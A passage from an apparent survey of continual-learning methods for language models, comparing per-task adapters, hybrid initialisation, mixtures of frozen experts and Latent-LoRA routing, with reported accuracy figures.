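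Separate adapters work best when tasks differ widely, each task has thousands of examples, and the system can identify the task for each input. A company with one adapter per customer or document type is in this position. Adding a task can't damage the others, and the company can replace a faulty adapter without changing the rest. The untuned model should remain an option, because on C-STANCE, a Chinese stance-detection task, it scored 0.62, while CaLLM scored 0.43 after training.

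Hybrid methods suit the many cases where some tasks are related and others are not. The simplest hybrid changes only the starting point for training. For each new task, Fisch and colleagues used a small classifier to decide whether to start from an earlier task's model or from the original pretrained one. In experiments with two earlier tasks at a time, this kept nearly all of the benefit when both tasks helped (42.4 percent, compared with 42.7 for always using the latest model) and avoided the loss when both were harmful. Every finished model stays unchanged, so nothing is forgotten. The classifier could make more mistakes as the number of earlier models grows, which the experiments did not test.

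CRAM shares experts only within groups of similar tasks, while Lou and colleagues combine frozen experts from several tasks for each input. With 100 tasks, most of the benefit came from selectively reusing specialised experts. Letting each router activate two experts instead of one raised final accuracy from 64.1 to 68.1 percent, while the expert shared by all tasks added only 0.4 points.

Latent-LoRA combines its compact separate adapters with an orthogonality penalty and a router. Compared with summing the adapters, adding the router raised the final average by 7 to 10 points on the 15 text-classification tasks and by 14 to 15 points on a more varied set of 15 language tasks. The penalty was very useful when all the adapters were active at once, but Rahimi Azghan and colleagues tested its effect only in that setting, without the router. Once a router reliably selects one frozen adapter,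 the others hardly affect the output, so the penalty has little interference left to prevent and may still restrict what each new adapter can learn.
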